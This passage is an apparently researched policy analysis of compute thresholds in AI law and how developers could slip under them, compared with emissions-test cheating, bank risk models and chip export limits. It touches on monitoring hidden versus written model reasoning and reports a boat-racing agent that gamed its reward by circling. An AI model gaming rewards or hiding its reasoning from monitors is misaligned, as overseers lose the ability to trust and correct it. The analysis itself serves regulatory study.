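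The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on providers, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, took effect six days earlier but did not change Article 51, which contains the 10²⁵ threshold.

The American thresholds are ten times higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), every developer of such a model must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration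 Portal* (2026) notes that Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315, which starts in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

There is no federal equivalent. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By 4 November 2026, Congress had passed no law with general rules for private AI systems, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026), so no such law overrides the states' thresholds.

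### Why lawmakers chose compute

The case for compute starts from an observed pattern. Models trained with more compute predict text better, better prediction usually brings more capability, and more capable models can do more harm. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend the measure on this basis, which gives a chain much like the one for serial depth:

training compute → prediction error → capability → risk

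They accept that every link is imperfect and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Its advantages are mostly practical.

A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the model and four for backpropagation. For N parameters and D tokens of training text, the total is therefore

C ≈ 6 · N · D

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, slightly below the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model.

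Outsiders can also check compute without seeing a model's design. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, so a training run of 10²⁵ operations would need at least 53,000 of them for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks. A cloud company that rented out the chips would know roughly how much compute its customer had used.

A developer well above the compute threshold would have to give up substantial capability to get below it, if the model's design and training method stayed the same. Training with less compute would produce a weaker model, so a company that did this to escape the rule would also reduce the risk.

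Finally, compute tracks cost. Heim and Koessler put the chip time for a 10²⁵ run at about $7 million in 2024 and for a 10²⁶ run at $70 million, so thresholds at these levels spare most start-ups and universities. This protection is shrinking because the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the smaller run would now cost about $3 million.

Heim and Koessler propose using training compute only as a first filter. Developers above the threshold would notify the regulator and test their models, and the test results, rather than compute, would determine which safety measures they must take. The EU and New York rules broadly follow this pattern.

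Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that her criticism misjudges the thresholds' limited role as a filter. This answers only half of her objection. A filter can tolerate false alarms, since each one only requires a company to submit a notification and run some tests. Misses are much worse, because nobody is obliged to examine a dangerous model below the threshold. Hooker's case therefore depends on how capable models below the threshold can become.

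### How capability comes apart from compute

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a legal article about rules that depend on unsuitable proxies, reports that the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Part of the fall came from cheaper chips and part from better methods. Cheaper chips push more models of modest ability above a compute threshold, while better methods let capable models stay below it. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the modest models, but it would also exclude more of the capable ones.

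The following illustration uses invented figures. Model A has 150 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens, which takes

6 × 150 billion × 20 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Two years later, better data and methods have halved the compute needed for the same ability. Model B has 75 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens. It matches Model A with 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 10% below the EU threshold. Model A's developer has to assess the risks of Model A, but Model B's developer has no such duty unless the Commission designates Model B.

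Whether Model B is below the threshold depends on what counts as training. Suppose its developer uses another 6 × 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning, and that a larger model with 500 billion parameters generated a trillion tokens of Model B's training text. At two operations per parameter per token, generating that text took 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| What counts | Model B's total | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
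| Pre-training only | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Both, plus writing the synthetic text | 1.06 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute, because the evidence linking compute to ability is about pre-training and because developers may fine-tune one model many times. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The AI Act's recital 111 goes further and includes synthetic data generation, so Model B would cross the EU threshold. But its developer could get back under by training on 7% less text, with hardly any loss of ability. Gaming the threshold this way is hard for a company far above it.

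Model B may have learned a great deal from the larger model that wrote its synthetic text, which is a form of distillation. But the recital mentions only the compute for generating the data, not for training the model that generated it. If the larger model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and 10²⁴ to write the text, only the 10²⁴ would count toward Model B's total.

A model can also become more capable without any more training compute if it writes a longer chain of thought at run time, or produces many answers and chooses the best. If Model B writes 10,000 tokens for each answer instead of 100, it uses a hundred times as much compute per answer, but its training compute doesn't change. Caparelli Piochi notes in *The Inference Gap* that smaller models that reason at length can outperform models fourteen times larger running at standard settings.

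DeepSeek-R1 is the best real example of a capable model below the EU threshold. Caparelli Piochi puts its training compute at about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold, and reports that it matched the published performance of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI thinks o1's training compute was probably above 10²⁵ FLOP but calls this speculative. Caparelli Piochi treats R1 as evidence about run-time reasoning, but o1 also reasons at length, so such reasoning can't explain how R1 matched it with less training compute. More efficient training probably explains much of the result. Whatever the explanation, R1 performed like the leading models while staying below the threshold. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, acknowledged to Out-Law, a legal news service, that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute.

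The one-third rule could miss fine-tuning that greatly changes the abilities of somebody else's model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Yet fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. These figures are from 2024, and developers of reasoning models have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, but a large change in ability could still take well under a third. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach that threshold.

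The rule is also loosest for modifications of the models trained with the most compute, which are likely to be the most capable. If a company knows that the original model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, it can use up to 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP to modify the model before it becomes a provider. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes a fallback for companies that can't know or estimate the original's compute. For a model with systemic risk, the fallback limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is a fiftieth of the limit in the example above.

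### Models near the thresholds

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that had probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it believed were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. Companies often don't publish enough information to calculate compute directly, so Epoch AI estimates it for some models from their benchmark scores. When tested on models whose compute was known, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10²⁵, below the American threshold, but if that is too low by a factor of 2.2, the true figure is 1.4 × 10²⁶, which is above it. The developer knows the true figure, and a regulator that can demand records could find it out, but the public can't tell whether the law covers such a model.

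The number of covered models is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027, when New York's law takes effect, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. For the EU threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. A threshold that covers a hundred or more models can hardly pick out the most advanced ones, as it was meant to.

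Experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so by April 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary, and Regnier said the threshold should change over time. A higher threshold would cover fewer models, but models like DeepSeek-R1 would fall even further below it. The Commission would then have to rely more on its power to designate models individually.

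There is no public evidence that any developer has deliberately kept a model below a threshold. FIZ Karlsruhe's *GPAI Consultation*, a response to the Commission's draft guidance, warned that FLOP figures give companies an incentive to avoid regulation even though their models are still risky. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) recommends ways to close possible loopholes, but defends thresholds because they make it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

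The lack of known cases of companies staying just below a threshold is only weak reassurance. If companies were aiming for 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, outside estimates that were off by up to a factor of 2.2 in either direction would range from about 4 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵, and outsiders would not see a cluster of models at that figure. The largest companies probably have little reason to stay below the thresholds, because competition pushes them far past and crossing one mostly means testing and paperwork. A smaller company near 10²⁵ has more to gain from staying below.

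Heavier consequences would strengthen the incentive. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed successor to New York's law that would require independent audits and might limit the computing resources AI companies use.

### Adding run-time compute and capability tests

Heim and Koessler discuss effective compute, a measure that adjusts the compute figure to account for better methods. In the illustration, methods had become twice as efficient, so Model B's 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP would count as 1.8 × 10²⁵, the same as Model A's. Effective compute is a better proxy for risk, but somebody has to work out how much more efficient each developer's methods are, usually by comparing what its models can do. The regulator then loses much of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

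For run-time reasoning, Caparelli Piochi proposes that companies declare the most reasoning they allow in a single call to a model. Auditors could check the declaration against usage logs. This would work for models that a company runs on its own machines. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run it for as long as they like, so for such models Caparelli Piochi would require only disclosure in the documentation.

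A limit per call would also do little to constrain agents, which may call a model hundreds of times for one task. A regulator could instead add up all the compute a model uses after release, but that total would mostly reflect the model's popularity. Model B uses about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for a 10,000-token answer, so six billion such answers would use as much compute as its pre-training, even if they were all harmless. Compute per task would be more informative, provided the regulator defined where a task ends.

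Caparelli Piochi's second proposal is to test models for dangerous capabilities at the largest reasoning budget their users will have. This is the most useful of the ideas, because it measures something closer to risk, and a test with a small budget can make a model look safer than it is. But it can't entirely replace the compute threshold, because the tests require a trained model and a regulator still has to decide which models to test. Regnier suggested supplementing the threshold with benchmarks and other indicators of capability. Heim and Koessler also consider adding the number of users, which would catch widely used models but is unknown before release.

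The third proposal is for companies to keep full records of the reasoning in high-risk uses and to disclose latent reasoning and any training that makes the written reasoning less faithful. This overlaps with what Redwood Research asks companies to report about depth. None of the three proposals covers distillation. For that, Caparelli Piochi suggests that companies disclose where a model's abilities came from.

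### Compute and depth compared

A serious weakness of both training compute and serial depth is that they count operations without measuring how well a model uses them. Better methods produce more capability per FLOP, and better pre-training produces more hidden reasoning per layer. Distillation gets around both measures, because a model that is shallow or trained with little compute can learn from one that is deeper or trained with more.

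When a model writes a longer chain of thought at run time, neither its training compute nor its serial depth changes. This is a failure for a compute threshold, because the model has become more capable and perhaps more dangerous, but it is the right result for depth, because the extra reasoning is in text that a monitor can read. If the model instead runs more hidden loops, its depth rises, as long as the assessor measures the setting in use, but its training compute still doesn't change.

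Training compute distinguishes today's models much better than NLS depth does. Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, used about 6,000 times as much compute as the model in PPC Land's example, so an error of a factor of 2.2 matters little except near a threshold. Gemma 3 1B and the deepest open models that reason in ordinary text differ in NLS depth by less than a factor of ten, and the counting method alone can change a figure by a factor of almost three. The definition of compute also leaves less room for argument. In the illustration, the choice of which training stages to count changed Model B's compute by 18%, while for DiffusionGemma, the choice of which steps count as readable changed the depth bound by a factor of about 26.

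A depth threshold would stay useful for longer than a compute threshold, at least while companies keep building ordinary transformers. At fivefold growth a year, frontier training compute increases tenfold in under a year and a half, while depth would take more than eleven years at Redwood Research's estimate of 22% a year. But depth has no equivalent of the cloud company's records, so anyone who wants to check it needs the model's design or the word of people who have seen it.

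A law could also use both measures, with a compute threshold deciding which companies must report and depth included in what they report. Redwood Research's disclosure proposal instead selects models by comparing them with the best public models of six months earlier. Such a rule adjusts automatically as models improve and would have covered a model like DeepSeek-R1 if it performed well enough, but a company can apply it only after training and evaluating a model.

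## Car emissions tests, bank capital rules and chip export limits

An AI developer that crosses a compute threshold mostly faces paperwork. Carmakers, banks and chip companies have faced technical limits with far more money at stake. In each industry, companies found ways to improve the measured figure by more than they improved what it was meant to represent. Some did this openly, and one committed crimes in the process.

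### Tuning a car for the laboratory

Governments want to cut the carbon dioxide (CO₂) and nitrogen oxides (NOx) that cars emit on real roads, because CO₂ warms the climate and NOx harms people's lungs. For decades, however, regulators relied on a laboratory test. A technician puts the car on rollers and drives it through a fixed sequence of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. Because the sequence never changes, regulators can compare cars, but engineers also know years in advance exactly what the car will have to do.

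Until 2017, Europe's car emissions test lasted about 20 minutes and involved only gentle acceleration. Carmakers could run it at the warm end of the permitted temperature range, on tyres that rolled easily, with a full battery and no heavy optional extras. They also had reason to fit technology that suited the test. A stop-start system, which switches the engine off when the car is stationary, saves a lot of fuel in a test where the car stands still for about a quarter of the time, but almost none on a motorway.

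The rules allowed most of this, and the official figures became steadily less informative. Independent estimates put the real CO₂ emissions of new European cars about 9% above the official figures in 2001 and about 40% above them by the mid-2010s. The official average fell from roughly 170 to 120 grams per kilometre over that period. Corrected for the gap, the average fell from about 185 to 168, so only about a third of the official improvement took place on the road.

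The EU began to replace the test with a longer and faster one in 2017, and since 2021 new cars have had to carry meters that record actual fuel use. The European Commission's first analysis of the readings found that petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more CO₂ than their official figures, so the new test had roughly halved the gap. But plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figures, largely because people charged them less often than the test assumed.

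### Volkswagen's defeat device

According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen installed software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. US law calls such software a defeat device and prohibits it.

One way to tell lawful tuning from deception is to imagine repeating the official test in a way the car cannot detect. A car on low-drag tyres would get the same result, because the tyres do reduce fuel use under test conditions, even if the result is a poor guide to ordinary driving. A rigged Volkswagen would fail, because it passed only by detecting the test. A regulator can deal with tuning by making the test more realistic, but a company willing to cheat can program its software to detect the new test too.

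The regulators' own checks did not find the device. The EPA tested only a few dozen cars a year, and the software could detect a laboratory test. The discovery came from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation investigating reports that European diesels passed their tests but polluted heavily on the road. It hired a team at West Virginia University to test diesels sold in the United States.

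Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them over five routes in California that covered motorways, cities and hills. They also drove one of the cars for nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. California's state laboratory put two of the cars through the official test.

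| Car | NOx on the road | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | About 0.4 times the limit |
| C | Within the limit, except about 10 times over it in the hills | Not tested |

The researchers ruled out several innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code or had high mileage. The laboratory test begins with a cold engine, but the engines were warm on the road, which normally lowers emissions. On the long drive, car B averaged six times the limit, yet it met the limit on flat stretches with the cruise control set to 120 km/h. Its equipment could evidently control emissions, at least in easy conditions.

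Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars. Their measurements showed a discrepancy but not its cause, which regulators had to find. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to a second engine calibration, meant to run only during certification tests.

The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015, alleging that the 2.0-litre cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. The case eventually covered about 590,000 cars, some from the 2009 model year, so the device had gone undetected in official tests for more than six years. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, along with $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. An award of only about $69,000 had funded the road tests (Carder, Besch and colleagues,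 2016).

A week after its notice, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices and warned manufacturers that it might require extra tests. Unfamiliar tests counter deception better than a more realistic fixed test does, because software cannot easily detect a test its designers have never seen.

### Europe's road tests

The EU was already preparing to test cars on the road when the scandal broke. ICCT (2014) had pooled measurements from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and 6,400 km, using data mostly from members of the working group drafting the EU's test. On average, the cars emitted about seven times the latest NOx limit.

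Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass a road test with portable instruments as well as the laboratory test. The EU sets the road limit by multiplying the laboratory limit by a tolerance called the conformity factor. The factor was 2.1 at first, so a new diesel could emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, against a laboratory limit of 80. It fell to 1.43 from 2020, which allowed 114 milligrams, and later to 1.1, which allows 88. Portable instruments are less precise than laboratory ones, but this could justify only part of the original factor. The rest gave carmakers time to redesign their engines.

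Roadside sensors have since recorded far lower NOx from diesels approved under these rules than from earlier ones, so the fix worked, even though the rules initially allowed a generous tolerance. But the rules specify the permitted temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, so engineers can still design for those conditions.

Later evidence also showed how much the laboratory test had missed. The ICCT analyzed European diesels built before the road tests and found "suspicious" NOx levels, which it considered a sign of a likely illegal defeat device, in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages. The ICCT set the thresholds for suspicion itself, and the law was less clear than in Volkswagen's case. European rules let carmakers reduce emissions controls when necessary to protect the engine, and many relied on that exception in ordinary cool weather. The EU's highest court later read the exception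 narrowly, so some of what carmakers had treated as lawful tuning had probably been illegal.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

Bank regulators want each bank to have enough capital to survive its losses. Capital here means mainly the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders suffer any. A bank with riskier loans needs more of it, so regulators compare capital with risk-weighted assets:

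capital ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets

A €100 loan with a risk weight of 100% counts as €100 of risk-weighted assets, and a €100 loan with a weight of 25% counts as €25. If a bank must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets, it needs €8 of capital for the first loan and €2 for the second.

In 1988 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, fixed the risk weights for a few broad categories. All ordinary company loans had the same weight, so a bank could earn more from the same capital by lending to riskier companies. The Basel II agreement, which took effect in 2007, tried to remove this incentive by tying the risk weight to each borrower's probability of default. Large banks could estimate that probability with their own models, subject to approval by supervisors. This was a more refined proxy, but it now came from the banks, which benefited from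 low estimates.

The financial crisis soon damaged confidence in the ratios. The Financial Stability Institute's *Basel III leverage ratio framework* (2017) notes that many banks had borrowed far too much while their risk-based ratios looked strong. But a risk model built in good faith can also fail to predict a crisis, so this alone does not show that banks had deliberately understated their risks.

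*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares different banks' estimates of the chance that the same company would default within a year. German supervisors approved the banks' models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a company could have loans from two banks when only one bank's estimate determined how much capital that bank needed. The other bank's portfolio was still awaiting approval, so its estimate had no such effect.

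The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower. At a typical level of risk, this reduced the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. The sample covered 1,603 banks, and the 45 that used models accounted for about half of the loans. Behn and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022.

They also compared the estimates with what happened to the borrowers. The table shows the capital needed for an unsecured loan of €100.

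| Bank's estimate of default risk | Actual defaults, relative to the estimate | Capital based on the estimate | Capital based on actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 9 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the capital needed for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The error was largest for the loans that looked safest, where a small cut in the estimate reduced the capital requirement most. Banks with smaller capital buffers also reported lower risks than other banks did for the same company in the same year.

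The most telling evidence is that banks charged higher interest rates on the loans under the model-based rules, although they reported less risk on them. They seem to have set those rates using a more accurate estimate of the risk than the one they gave the regulator.

The pattern Behn and colleagues found is subtler than Volkswagen's, and they do not accuse the banks of outright fraud. When a portfolio moved to the new rules, estimates of default risk for existing borrowers hardly changed, and a sudden drop would have attracted attention. But by 2010, banks' estimates had understated defaults by about one percentage point more on new loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made the year before. A bank could lower its estimates by leaving out doubts that don't appear in a company's accounts, such as a loan officer's poor opinion of the managers.

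Some of the bias could have arisen unintentionally. If several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic model will tend to offer the best terms and win the business. The recorded estimates will then be too low even if the models are right on average, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, but it doesn't explain why the banks charged higher interest.

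Supervisors had approved all of these models and still missed the problem. They checked hundreds of models one at a time and did not see the interest rates. Defaults among safe-looking loans are also rare. Among 200 loans from the first row of the table, whose actual default rate was 0.53%, about one company a year would default, and in roughly one year out of three none would, so a supervisor could easily see nothing wrong for several years. Behn and colleagues could see the pattern because the central bank's credit register let them compare many banks' estimates for the same companies.

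### Blunt limits behind a refined measure

The Basel Committee kept banks' risk models but added cruder limits as backstops. Its *Finalising Basel III* (2017) explains two of these limits, including the leverage ratio, which ignores risk and requires a bank's best-quality capital, called Tier 1, to be at least 3% of its total exposures. The risk-based rules require Tier 1 capital of at least 6% of risk-weighted assets. Leaving aside the extra buffers that many banks need, the leverage ratio is therefore stricter whenever the average risk weight is below 50%.

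A bank with €1,000 billion of exposures and an average risk weight of 30% needs €18 billion of capital under the risk-based rule (0.06 × 0.30 × 1,000) and €30 billion under the leverage ratio (0.03 × 1,000). If the bank adjusts its models until the average weight is 20%, the risk-based requirement falls to €12 billion, but the bank gains nothing because the leverage ratio still requires €30 billion.

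A leverage ratio would be a poor replacement for risk weights. When it is the stricter rule, a bank needs the same capital for a government bond as for a risky loan, so it has a reason to swap the bond for the loan. The ratio is useful as a backstop because it doesn't depend on anybody's estimate of risk, so it avoids the errors that occur in risk weights when banks misjudge or understate risk.

The output floor is less blunt. A bank also calculates its risk-weighted assets with standard weights set by supervisors, and its own figure can't count for less than 72.5% of that total:

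risk-weighted assets = max(model figure, 0.725 × standard figure)

Such a floor would have removed much of the problem with the German loans. With a standard risk weight of 100% and a capital requirement of 8%, it works out to 0.725 × 8 = €5.80 of capital for each €100 lent. Banks' estimates for the safest-looking loans implied €1.90, while actual defaults implied €6.10. This comparison is only illustrative, because the floor applies to a bank's total, not to individual loans.

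It is too early to tell whether the fix has worked. The committee originally planned for the floor to reach its full level by January 2027, but in the EU it will take full effect only in 2033. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) reports that it would then add about €500 billion, or 8% on average, to European banks' risk-weighted assets. Such an expensive limit attracts lobbying, and *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor* (Wilkes, 2026) describes a French push to soften it, which supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting.

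Of the options, making some temporary relief permanent would reduce the requirement most by 2033, according to *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026). Part of this relief lets a bank give companies without a credit rating a standard weight of 65% instead of 100% if its own model puts their default risk at 0.5% or less. The floor for such a loan then falls from €5.80 to about €3.80, and it again depends on the bank's own estimate, which the floor was meant to guard against.

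*Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* (Alexander, 2026) reports a French official's argument that supervisors have already dealt with the problem at its source, because inspections and repairs to the models have reduced the unjustified differences between banks. The European Central Bank's review, which began in 2017, involved more than 200 on-site examinations. But banks still have an incentive to report low risks, and supervisors had also inspected and approved the original German models.

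In March 2026, American regulators proposed going further than a floor. The largest banks would all use a single set of risk-based requirements, according to the Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* notes that this would end the use of internal models for credit and operational risk. Banks could no longer skew those estimates, but regulators would lose any information the models captured about individual borrowers.

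### Chips designed to fit under a limit

The US government wants to keep China's armed forces from benefiting from advanced AI, which takes large numbers of powerful chips to train. On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced limits on the chips that companies could sell to China without a licence (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The limits used two technical specifications as a proxy for a chip's usefulness in training advanced AI.

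Under the chip export limits, a chip needed a licence only if it had a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. Nvidia's A100 can perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is 624 × 8 = 4,992.

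Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's full performance but a link speed of 400. It later made a similar version of its next generation of chips, the H800. Slower links hamper training because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. But engineers can arrange the work so that chips communicate less, and DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train the model on which it built R1.

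Nvidia redesigned the chip legally and openly, and anyone could compare its specifications with the rule without an investigation. The agency revised the limits a year later. It explained, in a statement quoted by Export Compliance Daily, that chips below the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the 2023 rule dropped link speed, the specification Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips around. A chip now needed a licence if its total performance reached 4,800, regardless of its link speed. The rule also added performance density, which is total performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a total of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density reached 5.92, and a further set of limits covered chips with a density of at least 3.2, or with a total of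 at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6.

The law firm Hughes Hubbard's briefing *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* explains that the density limit is meant to stop buyers from combining a larger number of smaller chips. If Nvidia cut an A100 in half, each half would have a total performance of 2,496, far below 4,800, but its density would still be about 6, so it would need a licence. To get under the density limit, a designer has to spread the same performance over more silicon, which makes computing more expensive for the customer, a cost the 2022 rule did not impose.

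The table applies both rules to three chips, using their specifications.

| Chip | Total performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | Licence needed under 2022 rule | Licence needed under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 after the 2023 rule, with total performance just under the 2,400 limit. The H20 is much weaker than the A800 for training, so the 2023 rule did what the agency intended. But neither rule limited how fast a chip reads its memory, and the H20 does this faster than Nvidia's far more powerful H100. Memory speed matters most when a model is generating text. As developers moved to models that write long chains of thought, the H20 became more valuable than its total performance would suggest.

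CSET notes that the 2023 criteria also covered many more chips, including powerful gaming chips and weaker data-centre chips that nobody needs for training the most advanced models.

The US government began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025 and agreed that summer to grant them. In January 2026 it moved to case-by-case decisions on some stronger chips, such as Nvidia's H200, and included memory speed among the criteria. The 2023 repair improved how the limits measured chips, but its results are hard to judge because the government also changed how much it wanted to restrict.

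### What outsiders can check

The chip export limits are the closest of the three cases to a limit on serial depth, because engineers choose a model's depth at the design stage, as they do a chip's specifications. A published depth limit would probably lead to models that fall just below it, as the export limits led to the A800 and the H20. Companies would not need to be dishonest to do this, and what they changed to comply would depend on which specifications the rule left out.

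A backstop could also work for serial depth, but the output floor's formula would not. Banks' models and the standard weights usually disagree by a modest factor, so a floor at 72.5% of the standard figure still lets the models affect the result. For DiffusionGemma, the depth bound is 23,571 if people can read the states between rounds and 608,016 if they can't. A floor at 72.5% of the higher figure would be about 441,000, so even if everyone agreed that people can read the states, the model's official depth would be almost 19 times the lower figure. A simple test closer to the leverage ratio would suit depth better, such as asking whether the model passes anything except text from one step to the next. The answer would not depend on how a company counts steps or how readable it believes the model's hidden states are.

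The West Virginia road tests have no full equivalent for a closed model. The researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission or source code, and Volkswagen couldn't adjust the cars between tests. Outsiders can test what a closed model like Astra can work out without writing down its steps, which is closer to the target than a depth figure is. But a surprisingly good result could come from better training as easily as from extra depth, so it can't show that the company's depth figure is false. The company also runs the model on its own machines, so it could use fewer loops for an account that looked like a tester's. Anyone can download a model, count its steps and run it as they please only if it is open, as Gemma and Kimi K3 are.

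Checking a secret architecture therefore requires access that the company grants or the law compels. The German supervisors had that kind of access to the banks' models, but it was not enough while they examined the models one at a time. Researchers found the errors by comparing different banks' estimates for the same borrower. Similarly, an assessor of serial depth would learn more by applying one counting method to several companies' models than by checking each company's own calculation.

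## What a measure must satisfy before rules can rest on it

How accurate a depth figure needs to be depends on how a rule uses it. The least demanding rule would only make companies disclose the figure. An error would mislead people for a while, but researchers could question it and no company would lose the right to sell a model. A rule could also require further tests when the figure is high. A false alarm would then put a company through some weeks of unnecessary testing, while a miss would mean that nobody looked closely at a model that needed it.

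A measure has to be most reliable when a rule decides by it alone. A cap would forbid models above a certain depth, and a clearance would excuse models below it from other tests. If the measure is wrong, a cap can block a harmless model, and a clearance can release a dangerous one that nobody has examined. Developers also have more reason to distort a measure when more depends on it, so one that works for disclosure may stop working once it becomes a cap.

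### Why rules miss their purpose

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, takes its central idea from machine learning. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for points, assuming that it would have to race well to earn them. The agent scored more by driving in circles and repeatedly collecting the same power-ups, and it never finished the race. Governance misspecification is the legal equivalent, in which a rule relies on a proxy and fails to achieve its purpose.

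Such a rule can cover too much or too little. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it included new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. America's Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 covered too little. It added royalties to the price of digital recording equipment, but its definition left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the law did not cover a device that copied music from a hard drive. The judges recognised that any manufacturer could avoid the law by passing the music through a computer first. A rule on serial depth would have the same gap if a developer could restart the count by passing hidden states through a string of words.

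The article recommends that lawmakers regulate the target directly where they can. Where they need a proxy, they should say so in the law and explain what it is for. They should also check regularly whether the rule still works and make it quick to amend.

Regulating the target directly usually means replacing a bright-line rule with a standard. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer compared a speed limit of 55 miles an hour with an instruction to drive safely. Some driving below 55 is dangerous and some above it is safe, but drivers know what the limit requires and the police can enforce it. A standard, however, is harder to evade. Nvidia could redesign a chip to fit under the 2022 export limits, but a ban on all chips useful for training military AI would have covered any redesigned chip that was still useful for that purpose. The Sherman Act, an American competition law, sets a standard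 of this kind by making agreements in restraint of trade illegal.

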